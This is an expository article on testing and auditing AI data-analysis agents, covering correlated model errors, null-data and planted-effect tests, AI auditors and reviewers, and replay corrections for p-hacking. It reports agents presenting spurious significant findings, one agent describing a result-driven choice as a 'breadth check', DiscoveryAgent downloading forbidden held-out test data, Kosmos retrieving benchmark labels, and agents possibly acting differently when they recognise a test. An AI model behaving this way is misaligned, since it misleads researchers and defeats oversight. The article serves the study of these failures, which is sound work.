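Gao and Xiao ran 150 agents, 100 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6, without assigning them any beliefs. The agents received ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. They tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed, including whether it had become more efficient and whether trading volume had risen.

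Whether agents measured volume in dollars or in shares accounted for 95% of the variation between their volume results. Agents that used dollars found a typical rise of 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both figures can be right, because the fund's share price rose over those years. Agents that made the same choice got nearly identical answers, so the 150 runs were closer to two separate analyses than to 150.

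The agents also left out methods that people use. In an earlier project on similar questions, 58% of human teams had calculated relative changes from one period to the next. None of the 150 agents did this. They all fitted a straight-line trend, though Gao and Xiao note that the agents' instructions may have encouraged this. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) likewise found that agents' conclusions on the football data fell into two tight clusters, while the human teams' were spread more evenly.

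Agents running on the two Claude models tended to choose different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which measures whether one price change predicts the next. Every Opus agent used a variance ratio, which compares price swings over short and long periods. Someone who had run only the 50 Opus agents would have seen complete agreement on a measure that most Sonnet agents did not use. Of a further 35 agents running on OpenAI's Codex models, 34 counted volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents.

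The researchers then let the agents influence one another. After receiving written reviews from other AI agents, 42% changed a measure, but the estimates stayed just as spread out. Next, each agent saw the five highest-rated reports. Among agents that settled on the same kind of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%. But when measuring volume, 87% of the agents using dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those using shares switched to dollars, which suggests they were imitating the reports rather than responding to an argument. Agreement that appears only after agents have read one another's work is poor evidence, which is why the EHT kept its teams apart.

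### What agreement is worth

Averaging many runs of one model reduces random error but leaves any bias the runs share, just as averaging more noise pictures only made Einstein's face clearer. Copies of a model can also agree closely because of how the model works. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with their step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers from the same model were more likely to match with reasoning on. When the reasoning version is wrong, it would therefore be more likely to mislead a user who trusts an answer because it recurs.

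Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

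Other researchers have measured the correlation r that the formula for the effective number of independent teams needs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

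independent ones. However many models with this correlation one added, the number could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of their accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human readers had chosen, and a third of the questions were ones on which the readers were most divided.

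Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation separately for models from the same family and models from different families. The table shows the formula's results for a panel of nine, using both researchers' figures.

| Questions and models | Correlation of errors | Nine models are worth | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, seven families (Kohli) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.56 |
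| Mixed easier questions, same family (Chen) | 0.528 | 1.72 | 1.89 |
| Mixed easier questions, different families | 0.459 | 1.93 | 2.18 |
| Harder questions, same family | 0.402 | 2.13 | 2.49 |
| Harder questions, different families | 0.380 | 2.23 | 2.63 |

Choosing models from different families adds the equivalent of at most about a fifth of an independent analyst to a panel of nine. Even these figures may overstate the panel's independence when all its members agree. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). A standard calculation from the correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.1%. An average over pairs can miss a fault that affects every model at once, as in the earlier example of four teams that all see a ring.

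These correlations come from short questions with known answers. None of these studies measured r for complete data analyses, which often have no agreed answer from which to calculate an error. The market experiment suggests that models from different companies tend to choose different measures, so a mixed panel may reveal choices that copies of one model would miss. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends running any analysis many times with models from at least two companies. This is sensible for finding disagreements, but it gives much weaker grounds for trusting an agreement.

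### AI auditors

An auditor can also miss the same mistakes as the analyst. The auditor in the five-persona experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. With the neutral persona, it rejected 5% of its own model's runs and between 19% and 29% of the other models' runs. Sonnet 4.5 may have done better work, and the auditor did reject 41% and 48% of its own model's confirmation-seeking runs. But if Sonnet 4.5 regularly makes a mistake that it doesn't recognise as one, this audit would not have caught it.

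Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 30% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 9% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.36, that rate is 16.6%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 14.5%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. So a more accurate auditor can help more than a less related one.

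The correlations in this example come from an experiment on 15 openly available models, in which each model's verdict was read from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models wrongly accepted the same claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the verdicts, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

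Whether models favour their own work seems to depend on the task. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models checking answers about medical images favoured their own, even though the researchers had hidden who wrote each answer. The preference was stronger when the models' own answers were wrong. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or no such preference when four models revised text to follow instructions that a program could check.

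Comparing how often a model flags its own solutions and other models' solutions can also give a misleading picture of its leniency toward itself. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), GPT-5.2 checked solutions for illegitimate shortcuts and flagged 35.3% of its own and 41.9% of other models'. Two other auditors flagged only 21.6% of GPT-5.2's solutions, so GPT-5.2 judged its own solutions more strictly than they did.

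In the same paper, an AI auditor accepted a model's report that it had exhaustively checked that a number was prime. A human expert factored the number as 23 × 23 × 1,867. Doing the arithmetic would have prevented the auditor's mistake. An auditor's independence from the analyst matters much less when the auditor can rerun the calculation.

Two different models may find more of the errors that need judgement than two copies of the same model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a model from another company found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's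 ability rather than from combining models. Song also had to exclude some of the earlier same-model reviews because their records were unreliable.

Even a good auditor can miss selection if it sees only the final analysis. Miao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to review summaries of the analyses that their Claude agents had chosen to report. GPT-5.4 passed 137 of 160 (86%), with similar pass rates for the opposing beliefs. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics looked at 40 of the analyses, and a majority of reviewers found no major error in 31 (78%). The reviewers could judge whether an analysis was acceptable, but the summaries left out the other 99 that the agent had tried.

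### Blinding an AI analyst

The results on personas suggest that the most useful thing to hide from an agent is the answer the user wants. This is easy to do by giving a neutral instruction. Hiding the hypothesis is harder, and none of the three experiments with many analysts did so. A user could replace the column names with codes and randomly swap the group labels, then reveal the real ones after the agent has settled on its analysis. This would also make the agent less likely to recall a published result, which matters because some agents in Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs repeated the published finding about referees without analysing the data. But an agent that doesn't know what the columns mean can't use knowledge of the subject, such as the possibility that defenders get more red cards than forwards.

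Hiding information from a reviewer has had small effects so far. In Song's experiment, reviewers in a fresh session, without the earlier conversation or the original request, did not do significantly better than reviewers who continued the session in which the model wrote the work. Withholding only the original request slightly raised the scores of two weaker outside models and barely changed GPT-5.4's.

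Researchers can also commit to an analysis before the model that will run it exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes this for studies in which a language model labels data. In such studies, researchers can try many prompts and settings on current models until the labels support their claim. Under the proposed rule, they publish their prompt, settings and analysis in advance, along with a list of acceptable future models. They then use the first model on the list to be released.

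The researchers tested the rule on two tasks where there was nothing to find. In one, 20 models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common. In the other, the models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the later day had fewer about half the time. Each model used 11 combinations of prompt and settings. The researchers counted a combination as a successful manipulation if the model using it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

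On the next model, 17 of 23 manipulations failed in the review task and 32 of 44 failed in the diary task. The researchers then followed their own rule by registering the experiment on 25 March 2026 and running it on the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, which came out six days later. Six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. The median wait for a new model was 10.3 days over the period they studied.

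Their full results for the diary task help explain this success. Of 184 usable combinations of model and settings, 44 (24%) crossed the 53% line. Combinations that crossed it on one model crossed it again on the next in 12 of 44 cases (27%). Searching beforehand therefore gave a dishonest researcher almost no advantage, which is what the rule is meant to achieve. But 24% is a high rate of false findings, because the 53% line is lenient for 100 diaries. A conventional significance test would have required 59%.

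The rule works because the model is the measuring instrument, and a new model measures differently. If an agent has instead written a program to analyse a fixed dataset, a new model that runs the program will get the same number. Switching models helps only if the researcher leaves some of the analysis for the new model to design, and even then the new model may tend to make the same choices as the old one.

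### Mapping the disagreement

Disagreement between agents, like disagreement between human teams, can be useful information. Miao and colleagues turn it into a measurement that they call the agentic bootstrap. They collected the statistical models that agents with favourable, unfavourable and neutral beliefs had tried on the immigration question, and kept the 4,392 that passed an AI review. They then asked how unusual a reported result would be in that collection. Their m-value is

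m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result as low or lower, share with a result as high or higher)

An m-value concerns different analyses of the same data, unlike a p-value, which concerns what would happen if the same analysis were run on different data. If 1.5% of the analyses give a result at least as low as the reported one, the m-value is 0.03.

Results varied widely across the collection of analyses. The middle 95% had z-scores (the estimate divided by its standard error) from −5.3 to 2.9. A z-score beyond about 2 in either direction counts as significant, so acceptable analyses of the same data could support a significant effect in either direction. The middle 95% of effect estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as a typical analysis's own 95% confidence interval. Building the collection cost about $100.

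Of 897 analyses reported by human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they were typical of the collection. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with selective reporting, but it could also mean that people and agents prefer different methods. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried, and this gap was larger in the market experiment. A low m-value is a reason to ask why an analysis differs from what agents usually do, but it doesn't show that the analysis is wrong.

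In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) look for the choices behind the disagreement. Their system reads the code and report from each analysis and groups the decisions into forks, each a question with alternative answers, such as how to treat players whose skin tone nobody rated. Across 204 AI analyses and 19 human analyses of the football data, they found 317 forks. Only 17 were pivotal, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached the fork and were substantially divided over it. The method of calculating standard errors, a detail many readers would skip, had the largest influence on whether an AI analysis supported the hypothesis.

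From the written reports alone, the system could recover only about 64% of the AI analysts' decisions and 53% of the human analysts'. Even with the code, the 17 pivotal forks predicted only about a quarter of the variation in the AI analysts' verdicts in analyses held back for testing. ForkSCOPE also provides a form of blinding by showing which forks matter but not which way each option moves the result, so a person can judge the options without knowing which would give the result they want.

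Gao and Xiao concluded from their 150 agents that repeated runs mostly rediscover the same choices. They therefore built a system in which one agent lists the possible choices for a study and another rejects the indefensible ones before anyone sees a result. A third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks its code. When they applied the system to ten published papers, the share of combinations that kept both the direction and the statistical significance of a paper's result ranged from 0% to 78%. Analyzing each paper cost between $28 and $96. They did not choose all ten papers at random, so these figures don't show how fragile published findings are in general.

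### The risk of selective reporting

Having so many acceptable analyses also makes it easy to choose a result. In the immigration data, 2.5% of the acceptable analyses had a z-score above 2.9. Someone who wanted a positive effect and drew 100 of the acceptable analyses at random would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one such result. An agent's analyses aren't independent draws, so the true figure may differ. A run of about 100 analyses took roughly 15 minutes and cost $1.68. The chosen analysis could pass review because it need not contain any errors.

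Publishing the whole spread of results is a partial defence, because the spread depends on the personas given to the AI analysts. If 70% of runs support a hypothesis, that doesn't mean it has a 70% chance of being true, and a different persona could change that share by tens of percentage points. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their exact prompts along with the code and data. Readers would also need to know how many batches were run, because a user could discard an inconvenient batch of 150 analyses as easily as a single one.

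## Planted effects and null data as tests of AI assistants

A reader of an agent's report usually can't tell how many other analyses the agent tried, but anyone can give the agent data that contain no effect and measure how often it reports one.

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 trials of a programme to help people find work. Each trial had 2,000 participants at four sites, and half of those at each site, chosen at random, joined the programme. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes measured after six and twelve months, such as employment, earnings and self-rated health.

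The prompt told each agent that the team "needs one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". It invited the agent to compare outcomes, dates and groups of participants, and asked it to discuss how exploratory the finding was. A codebook specified the basic method, a regression of the outcome on programme membership, and the agent chose everything else.

| Model | Reports led by a significant finding | Of these, no concrete reason for doubt in the opening | Of these, corrected for multiple tests somewhere |
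|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 (98%) | 85% | 58% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 (88%) | 70% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 (74%) | 31% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 (54%) | 35% | 96% |

The statistical tests worked. When the researchers ran programs that GPT-6-Luna had written for this kind of trial on thousands of new datasets with no effect, the programs gave a significant result 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the expected 5%. The false findings came from the agents' freedom to choose among many comparisons. Nine outcomes at two dates allow 18 simple comparisons, and at least one can easily look significant by chance, as in Meta's A/B tests. Dividing the participants into groups adds many more. The agents reported running a median of 90 to 378 tests, depending on the model. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* likewise attributes most of its agents' false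 findings on null data to agents misunderstanding significance or trusting the most significant of several models.

The rates also depend on what counts as a false finding. Sonnet 5.5 said in the opening of 65% of its significant reports that the finding failed, for example because it did not survive a correction for the number of tests, and Opus 5.5 did so in 54%. Excluding those reports lowers the rates to about a quarter for both Claude models but leaves GPT-6-Luna's at 97%. Every prompt asked for a finding, so these figures don't show how often an agent would go wrong if the user named one outcome in advance.

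### Treatments that never happened

Simulated data may be unusually tidy, so Gunsilius and colleagues also used data from three published studies: a trial of a workplace health programme, a trial of a financial information video for working mothers, and a survey about ethical shopping. In the two trials, they shuffled the record of who had received the treatment. In the survey, they added a column assigning half the respondents to an information module that never existed. GPT-6-Luna led with a significant effect in 99 of 102 such datasets.

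An agent that never reported anything would pass every null-data test, so the researchers also planted real effects. The programme raised employment at twelve months by 6.2 percentage points in one set of simulated trials and by 9.6 points in another. The rise in employment also changed hours, earnings and enrolment in training at twelve months. A test of employment chosen in advance would detect the smaller effect 78.8% of the time and the larger one 99.0% of the time.

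GPT-6-Luna reported a significant finding in all 198 usable datasets with a planted effect, but it had also reported one 98% of the time when there was no effect. By the rule used for the planted rings and disks, its report of a finding therefore multiplies the odds that the programme had an effect by only 1/0.98, or about 1.02. In 12 of the 99 datasets with the smaller effect, it also led with an outcome that the programme had not changed.

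### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a way to correct an agent's p-value for this kind of choice. If an analysis is fixed in advance and there is no effect, a valid test gives a p-value of u or less with probability u. An agent that chooses its analysis after seeing the results may report it mainly when its p-value is small. The correction estimates how strongly the agent's choice depends on the result, and works as follows:

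1. The agent analyses the full dataset, reports a p-value of u and saves its program.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the saved program on each. Those with a p-value of u or less are favourable, and the rest are unfavourable.
3. A fresh agent with the original prompt analyses each of a number of subsamples of both kinds, without seeing the first agent's choice.
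4. The researcher calculates how often the fresh agents choose the original analysis. This share is a₁ for favourable subsamples and a₀ for unfavourable ones.

The corrected value is

p = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

Suppose u is 0.04, a₁ is 0.6 and a₀ is 0.25, and imagine 10,000 datasets with no effect. By chance, the analysis gives a p-value of 0.04 or less in 400 of them, and the agent chooses it in 240 of those. It also chooses the analysis in 2,400 of the other 9,600. The agent therefore reports this analysis 2,640 times, and the p-value is 0.04 or less in 240 of those reports. The corrected p-value is 240/2,640, or about 0.091, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

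If the agent is equally likely to choose the analysis whether or not the result is favourable, the p-value stays at 0.04. If it chooses the analysis only when the result is favourable, the corrected value is 1, because any analysis it chose was certain to have a small p-value.

The researchers applied this to the survey data on immigration and support for welfare. GPT-6-Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes and reported the one on support for the unemployed, with a p-value of 0.0123, because it had "the clearest negative estimate". But in its log, the model described the extra regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". In the replays, agents chose that analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. After correction for this selection, the p-value was 0.030, which is still significant.

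They also tested the correction by planting a known selection rule. They told agents to report a named analysis if it gave a significant negative result, and otherwise the most negative alternative. The correction raised the p-value from 0.026 to 0.366, close to the 0.350 they got by applying the rule mechanically to 20,000 subsamples.

The table shows how often GPT-6-Luna's findings were significant before and after correction. A corrected finding counts as significant only if the upper confidence bound on its p-value is below 0.05. The researchers used 640 replays for each dataset in the first row and 240 for each dataset in the other rows.

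| Data | Agent's own p-value | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Real data, invented or shuffled treatment | 97.1% | 5.9% |
| Planted effect of 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% |
| Planted effect of 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% |

The correction removes nearly all the false findings, but it also removes some real ones. A user who already knows the question would do better to choose the test in advance, which detects the smaller effect 79% of the time instead of 50%.

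The agents' own corrections were less reliable, because each agent counted only the tests it happened to run. On data about New Jersey's minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the replay correction gave 0.053. When other copies of Sol analysed subsamples of the same data, they counted between 6 and 194 tests.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the p-value would be valid if someone had fixed the analysis in advance. It can't fix a programming error or a misleading comparison. It also relies on the agents to describe their analyses accurately and to recognise when two analyses match. For the minimum-wage data, the researchers used a stronger model to do the matching.

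The user must write the prompt before seeing any results and not change it afterward, because the replays can't account for a user who dislikes the first answer and asks again. The data must also consist of independent units that the researcher can sample separately, such as people or whole countries. This excludes ordinary time series, including Gao and Xiao's market data.

Another assumption is that the agent's choices depend on the results in much the same way for a small sample as for the full data. This can fail if a rival analysis shows a clear effect among 2,000 people but not among 200. The agent might then prefer the rival analysis in the full data but ignore it in the replays, and running more replays would not fix this.

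The agent must also repeat its original analysis often enough for researchers to measure how often it does so. With the open-ended prompt, GPT-6-Luna repeated its original analysis in only 10.1% of favourable replays and 0.31% of unfavourable ones. For 19 of the 99 null datasets, no replay matched the original analysis, so the researchers had no estimate and treated the finding as not significant. A narrower question makes matches more likely.

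Even when all these conditions hold, the correction detects only choices that depend on the results. An agent that makes the same mistaken assumption about every dataset will choose the same analysis in favourable and unfavourable subsamples, so its p-value will not change. The correction would miss the left-bright prior in the two-pixel problem for this reason. On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated its analysis in 90.2% of favourable replays and 90.4% of unfavourable ones. The similar rates are good evidence that it was not selecting for significance, but they don't show that the analysis was right.

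### Altered claims in research reports

An agent can also introduce mistakes when it writes up its results. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted such mistakes to test whether an AI auditor could find them. The DiscoveryAgent research system saves its queries, results and successive versions of its code in an organised record that an audit agent can search.

The researchers took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the work look better. Some alterations inflated a result or sample size, and others removed a caveat or described a validation that never happened. They made five versions, each with a different set of claims altered. Claude models inserted the alterations, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 models as auditors. The auditors labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

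They scored the auditors with F1, which combines the share of altered claims that an auditor flags with the share of its flags that are correct. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965 out of 1 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.667, so Sol must have missed most of the alterations when it had only the report.

Auditors did worse with the records of two other research systems, even though those records often contained the evidence. In one case, an altered report gave the coverage of one wavelength band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary only pointed to another file with the true figure. In another case, the altered report left out a warning that the same data had been used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was scattered across separate experiments, and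 all three auditors missed the omission.

The three systems wrote different reports, so some alterations may have been easier to find than others. DiscoveryAgent kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted for difficulty ratings from other language models. But the test measures only whether a report matches its record. If a report faithfully described a wrong analysis, the auditor could correctly label the claim as supported.

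Queen and colleagues also asked eight people to spend up to an hour looking for errors in a paper with 36 planted ones. Four had the paper and its code but could not use AI tools. They found one planted error between them, an average of 0.25 each. The other four also had the research record and an audit agent, and found an average of 3.5 each, still only about a tenth of the total. Because the second group had both the record and AI help, the study can't separate the effects of the two.

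An audit agent also found a serious error that nobody had planted. In an earlier run, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the held-out test data for a protein task, despite instructions not to. The record showed when this happened, so the researchers could rerun the work from an earlier point with tighter controls.

### Planted errors for AI reviewers

AI reviewers that see only a finished paper have a harder job. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a wrong sign in a minor term, to blatant, such as percentages that added up to more than 100. Twelve AI reviewers read the altered papers and clean copies.

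Given a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions helped the weaker reviewers most. Claude Code, an agent running Opus 4.7, found 28.8% with the short prompt and 61.0% with the detailed one. It wrote programs to check the numbers when given the detailed prompt, but only read the paper and replied when given the short one.

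Claude Code could also download the papers that a preprint cited, but it never did. The researchers' own reviewer, Skepthical, has to read them. Skepthical found 46.7% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 26.7% for the next best system. It had no such advantage in machine learning, where the models' prior knowledge of the literature seemed better.

The false-alarm rate is the share of a reviewer's criticisms that were wrong. It was below 10% for most reviewers, but a reviewer that makes many criticisms can still make a fair number of mistakes at that rate. GPT-5.5 with the short prompt made 131 criticisms of the 15 clean machine-learning papers, and 12 (9%) were false, which is almost one per paper. Criticisms of the mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

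In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of 11 systems found 71 of them, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were deletions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. Combining different models found additional errors, but running the same model three times did not. The study did not measure false alarms, so combining reviewers may also produce more false criticisms.

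### A small oversight test

Suppose a laboratory wants to use an agent to analyse its trials. It first fixes the model, the prompt, the tools and a rule for what counts as a finding. It then makes 100 null datasets from its own past trials by shuffling who received the treatment, and runs the agent on each in a new session. If the agent reports an effect in 12 of them, its estimated false-finding rate is 12%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 20%. (If it reported none, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 3%.)

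An agent with a true rate of 5% would produce 12 or more false findings less than 1% of the time, so the laboratory can conclude that this agent's true rate is above 5%, but it can't say precisely how far above. With 400 datasets and 48 false findings, the interval would narrow to about 9% to 16%.

The laboratory also needs to know how often the agent misses real effects. It plants an effect of a size it cares about in another 100 datasets, and the agent reports the right effect in 70. If 100 of 1,000 future questions have a real effect of that size, the agent would report about 70 of them, along with 108 false effects (12% of the other 900), so only 39% of its findings would be real. That share would be about 56% if the true rate of false findings were 6%, and 28% if it were 20%. The laboratory might decide to repeat every positive finding on new data, or to narrow the prompt and run the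 test again.

The 100 null datasets should come from several trials. Shuffled copies of one trial have the same participants and missing values, so an agent might respond to the same peculiarity in all 100. The interval would then be too narrow, because it assumes the datasets are independent.

### Whether test results carry over to ordinary work

An agent that recognises a test may be more careful than usual. In early experiments, Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents noticed when the sample size in the codebook didn't match the subsample, and spent time trying to explain the difference. The researchers then changed the codebook to match each subsample. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also named Card and Krueger, who wrote the original minimum-wage study, in 18.7% of its sessions. Disguising the variable names, years and places reduced this to 10.6%.

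An agent could behave differently if it recognises a famous dataset or, separately, if it suspects it is being tested. For the three studies with invented or shuffled treatments, the researchers searched the logs of 24,542 sessions for the original authors and titles and found no mentions. This result is reassuring but inconclusive, because an agent can recognise something without writing it down, and only summaries of the GPT models' reasoning are available.

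A laboratory can make the agent less likely to recognize test datasets by mixing them into ordinary work, with the same prompt and file format. It could also tell the agent, truthfully and in every job, that some of the datasets are tests. LIGO's analysts had a similar warning when the Big Dog signal arrived. If the warning makes the agent more careful, it will be more careful in real work too. The test results would be misleading if the warning appeared only in the tests.

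Planted effects may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. The planted employment effects were large enough for an ordinary statistical test to detect 80% or 99% of the time, and they were in an outcome that any agent would examine. Real effects can be smaller or take a form that nobody thought to plant. Planted errors have the same problem. AI reviewers found Litvak's first set so easily that Litvak replaced it with a harder one. The score of 71 therefore partly reflects Litvak's choice of difficulty. Nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. Planting effects and errors of several sizes at least shows where an agent starts to miss them.

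Rates measured with one model or prompt may not hold for another. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment in which Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs about immigration. They first corrected the published data file, which assigned some respondents to the wrong country. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the original experiment, 22 of 37 agents still reported a significant effect that matched their assigned belief. None of the agents using Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna did.

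GPT-6-Luna reported false findings in 97 of 99 null trials when asked for something compelling, so the result above does not show that it resists bias in general. Sonnet 5.5's behavior also varied by task. It led with a significant finding in 74% of the null trials, but in 97% of replays on the minimum-wage data it declined the prompt's request to lead with the most statistically compelling result. A laboratory should therefore test the exact combination of model, prompt and type of data it plans to use, and repeat the test when any of these changes.

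### Keeping a record of planted data

Researchers who plant data have to keep a record of it, or it may later be mistaken for a discovery, as the forgotten signal GW070605 nearly was. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which describes a system that writes and checks research papers, gives a good example. To test the system's auditor, the researchers planted false citations and exaggerated claims in a finished paper. They recorded each edit's identifier, its file, and the wording before and after. One edit changed "not significant at 20% noise" to "significant at every noise rate". Their script stops if an edit doesn't apply exactly once.

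For a planted dataset, the record should include:

- the original and altered files, with the code and random seed that produced the change
- the size and location of the planted effect, or a statement that there is none
- the date, the model version, the full prompt and the settings
- the names of the people who knew about the test
- the agent's complete output, and the date on which someone removed the planted file from use

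Null datasets should be handled the same way as planted effects. A trial with shuffled treatment labels looks like a real trial, and someone who found it years later could mistake it for evidence that the treatment doesn't work. The record should also list abandoned tests, because the laboratory could otherwise keep only the batches in which its agent did well.

The agent must not be able to read this record before the test ends. DiscoveryAgent downloaded its test data despite an instruction not to. Queen and colleagues excluded another system, Kosmos, from the same protein comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet. The record should be kept on a system the agent can't reach, where someone outside the test can open it if anyone starts to mistake a planted result for a discovery.

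## Varying what an AI assistant expects

The replay correction can't detect an assumption that an agent makes about every dataset. To find such an assumption, a researcher has to change it and see whether the answer changes. Feng and colleagues could do this by swapping one diffusion model for another, but researchers working with a language model have only four rougher methods.

Researchers can rename the variables or scramble the names, so that a column of bearing temperatures becomes "feature3". The model then has no name to prompt its expectations about bearings, but it also loses information that could help its analysis. Researchers can also state a belief in the prompt or switch to another base model, though either changes more than the model's expectations.

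Researchers can instead leave the agent's expectations alone and change the simulated world it studies. For example, they can make the force between two electric charges fall in inverse proportion to the distance instead of its square. Rodgers recommended a check like this for complicated retrievals. A method with the left-bright prior would fail it, because the contrast it reports would stay the same when the true contrast changed.

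### Eleven datasets and five changes

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, from April 2026, combines new names and stated beliefs with null data. The researchers gave GPT-5.2-Codex eleven datasets from earlier studies, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Before each run, the researchers made one of five changes:

- They added irrelevant columns.
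- They replaced every column name with a generic one.
- They shuffled the names among the columns.
- They opened the question with a strong belief that the answer was yes.
- They opened it with a strong belief that the answer was no.

They ran each version 20 times on the real data and 20 times on null data made by shuffling every column separately, for a total of 200 runs per dataset.

A dataset passed the "Yes" check if the average answer on the real data was significantly above 50. The Overlap check compared the answers on real data with the answers on noise:

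overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_null(x)) dx

Here f_real and f_null are smoothed distributions of the agent's scores. The overlap is 0 if the two distributions have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. A dataset passed if its overlap was below 0.2.

| Question | Average answer, real data | Average answer, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get better ratings? | 69.9 | 7.2 | 0.00 | Both |
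| Do modern humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 93.9 | 26.5 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 64.3 | 23.2 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 70.0 | 30.4 | 0.07 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53.5 | 29.8 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do pupils do better with fewer students per teacher? | 55.8 | 17.3 | 0.28 | "Yes" only |
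| Do group size and location decide contests between capuchin monkeys? | 29.9 | 24.5 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people take hurricanes with feminine names less seriously? | 27.6 | 21.1 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified web page help dyslexic readers read faster? | 21.4 | 24.6 | 0.68 | Neither |
| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 20.5 | 30.5 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's reliance on the majority vary with age and culture? | 34.5 | 31.9 | 0.84 | Neither |

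The agent wasn't necessarily wrong about the five datasets that failed both checks, since its average answer to each was no. But relying on a single run is dangerous, because the agent answered yes at least once for each of the eleven datasets.

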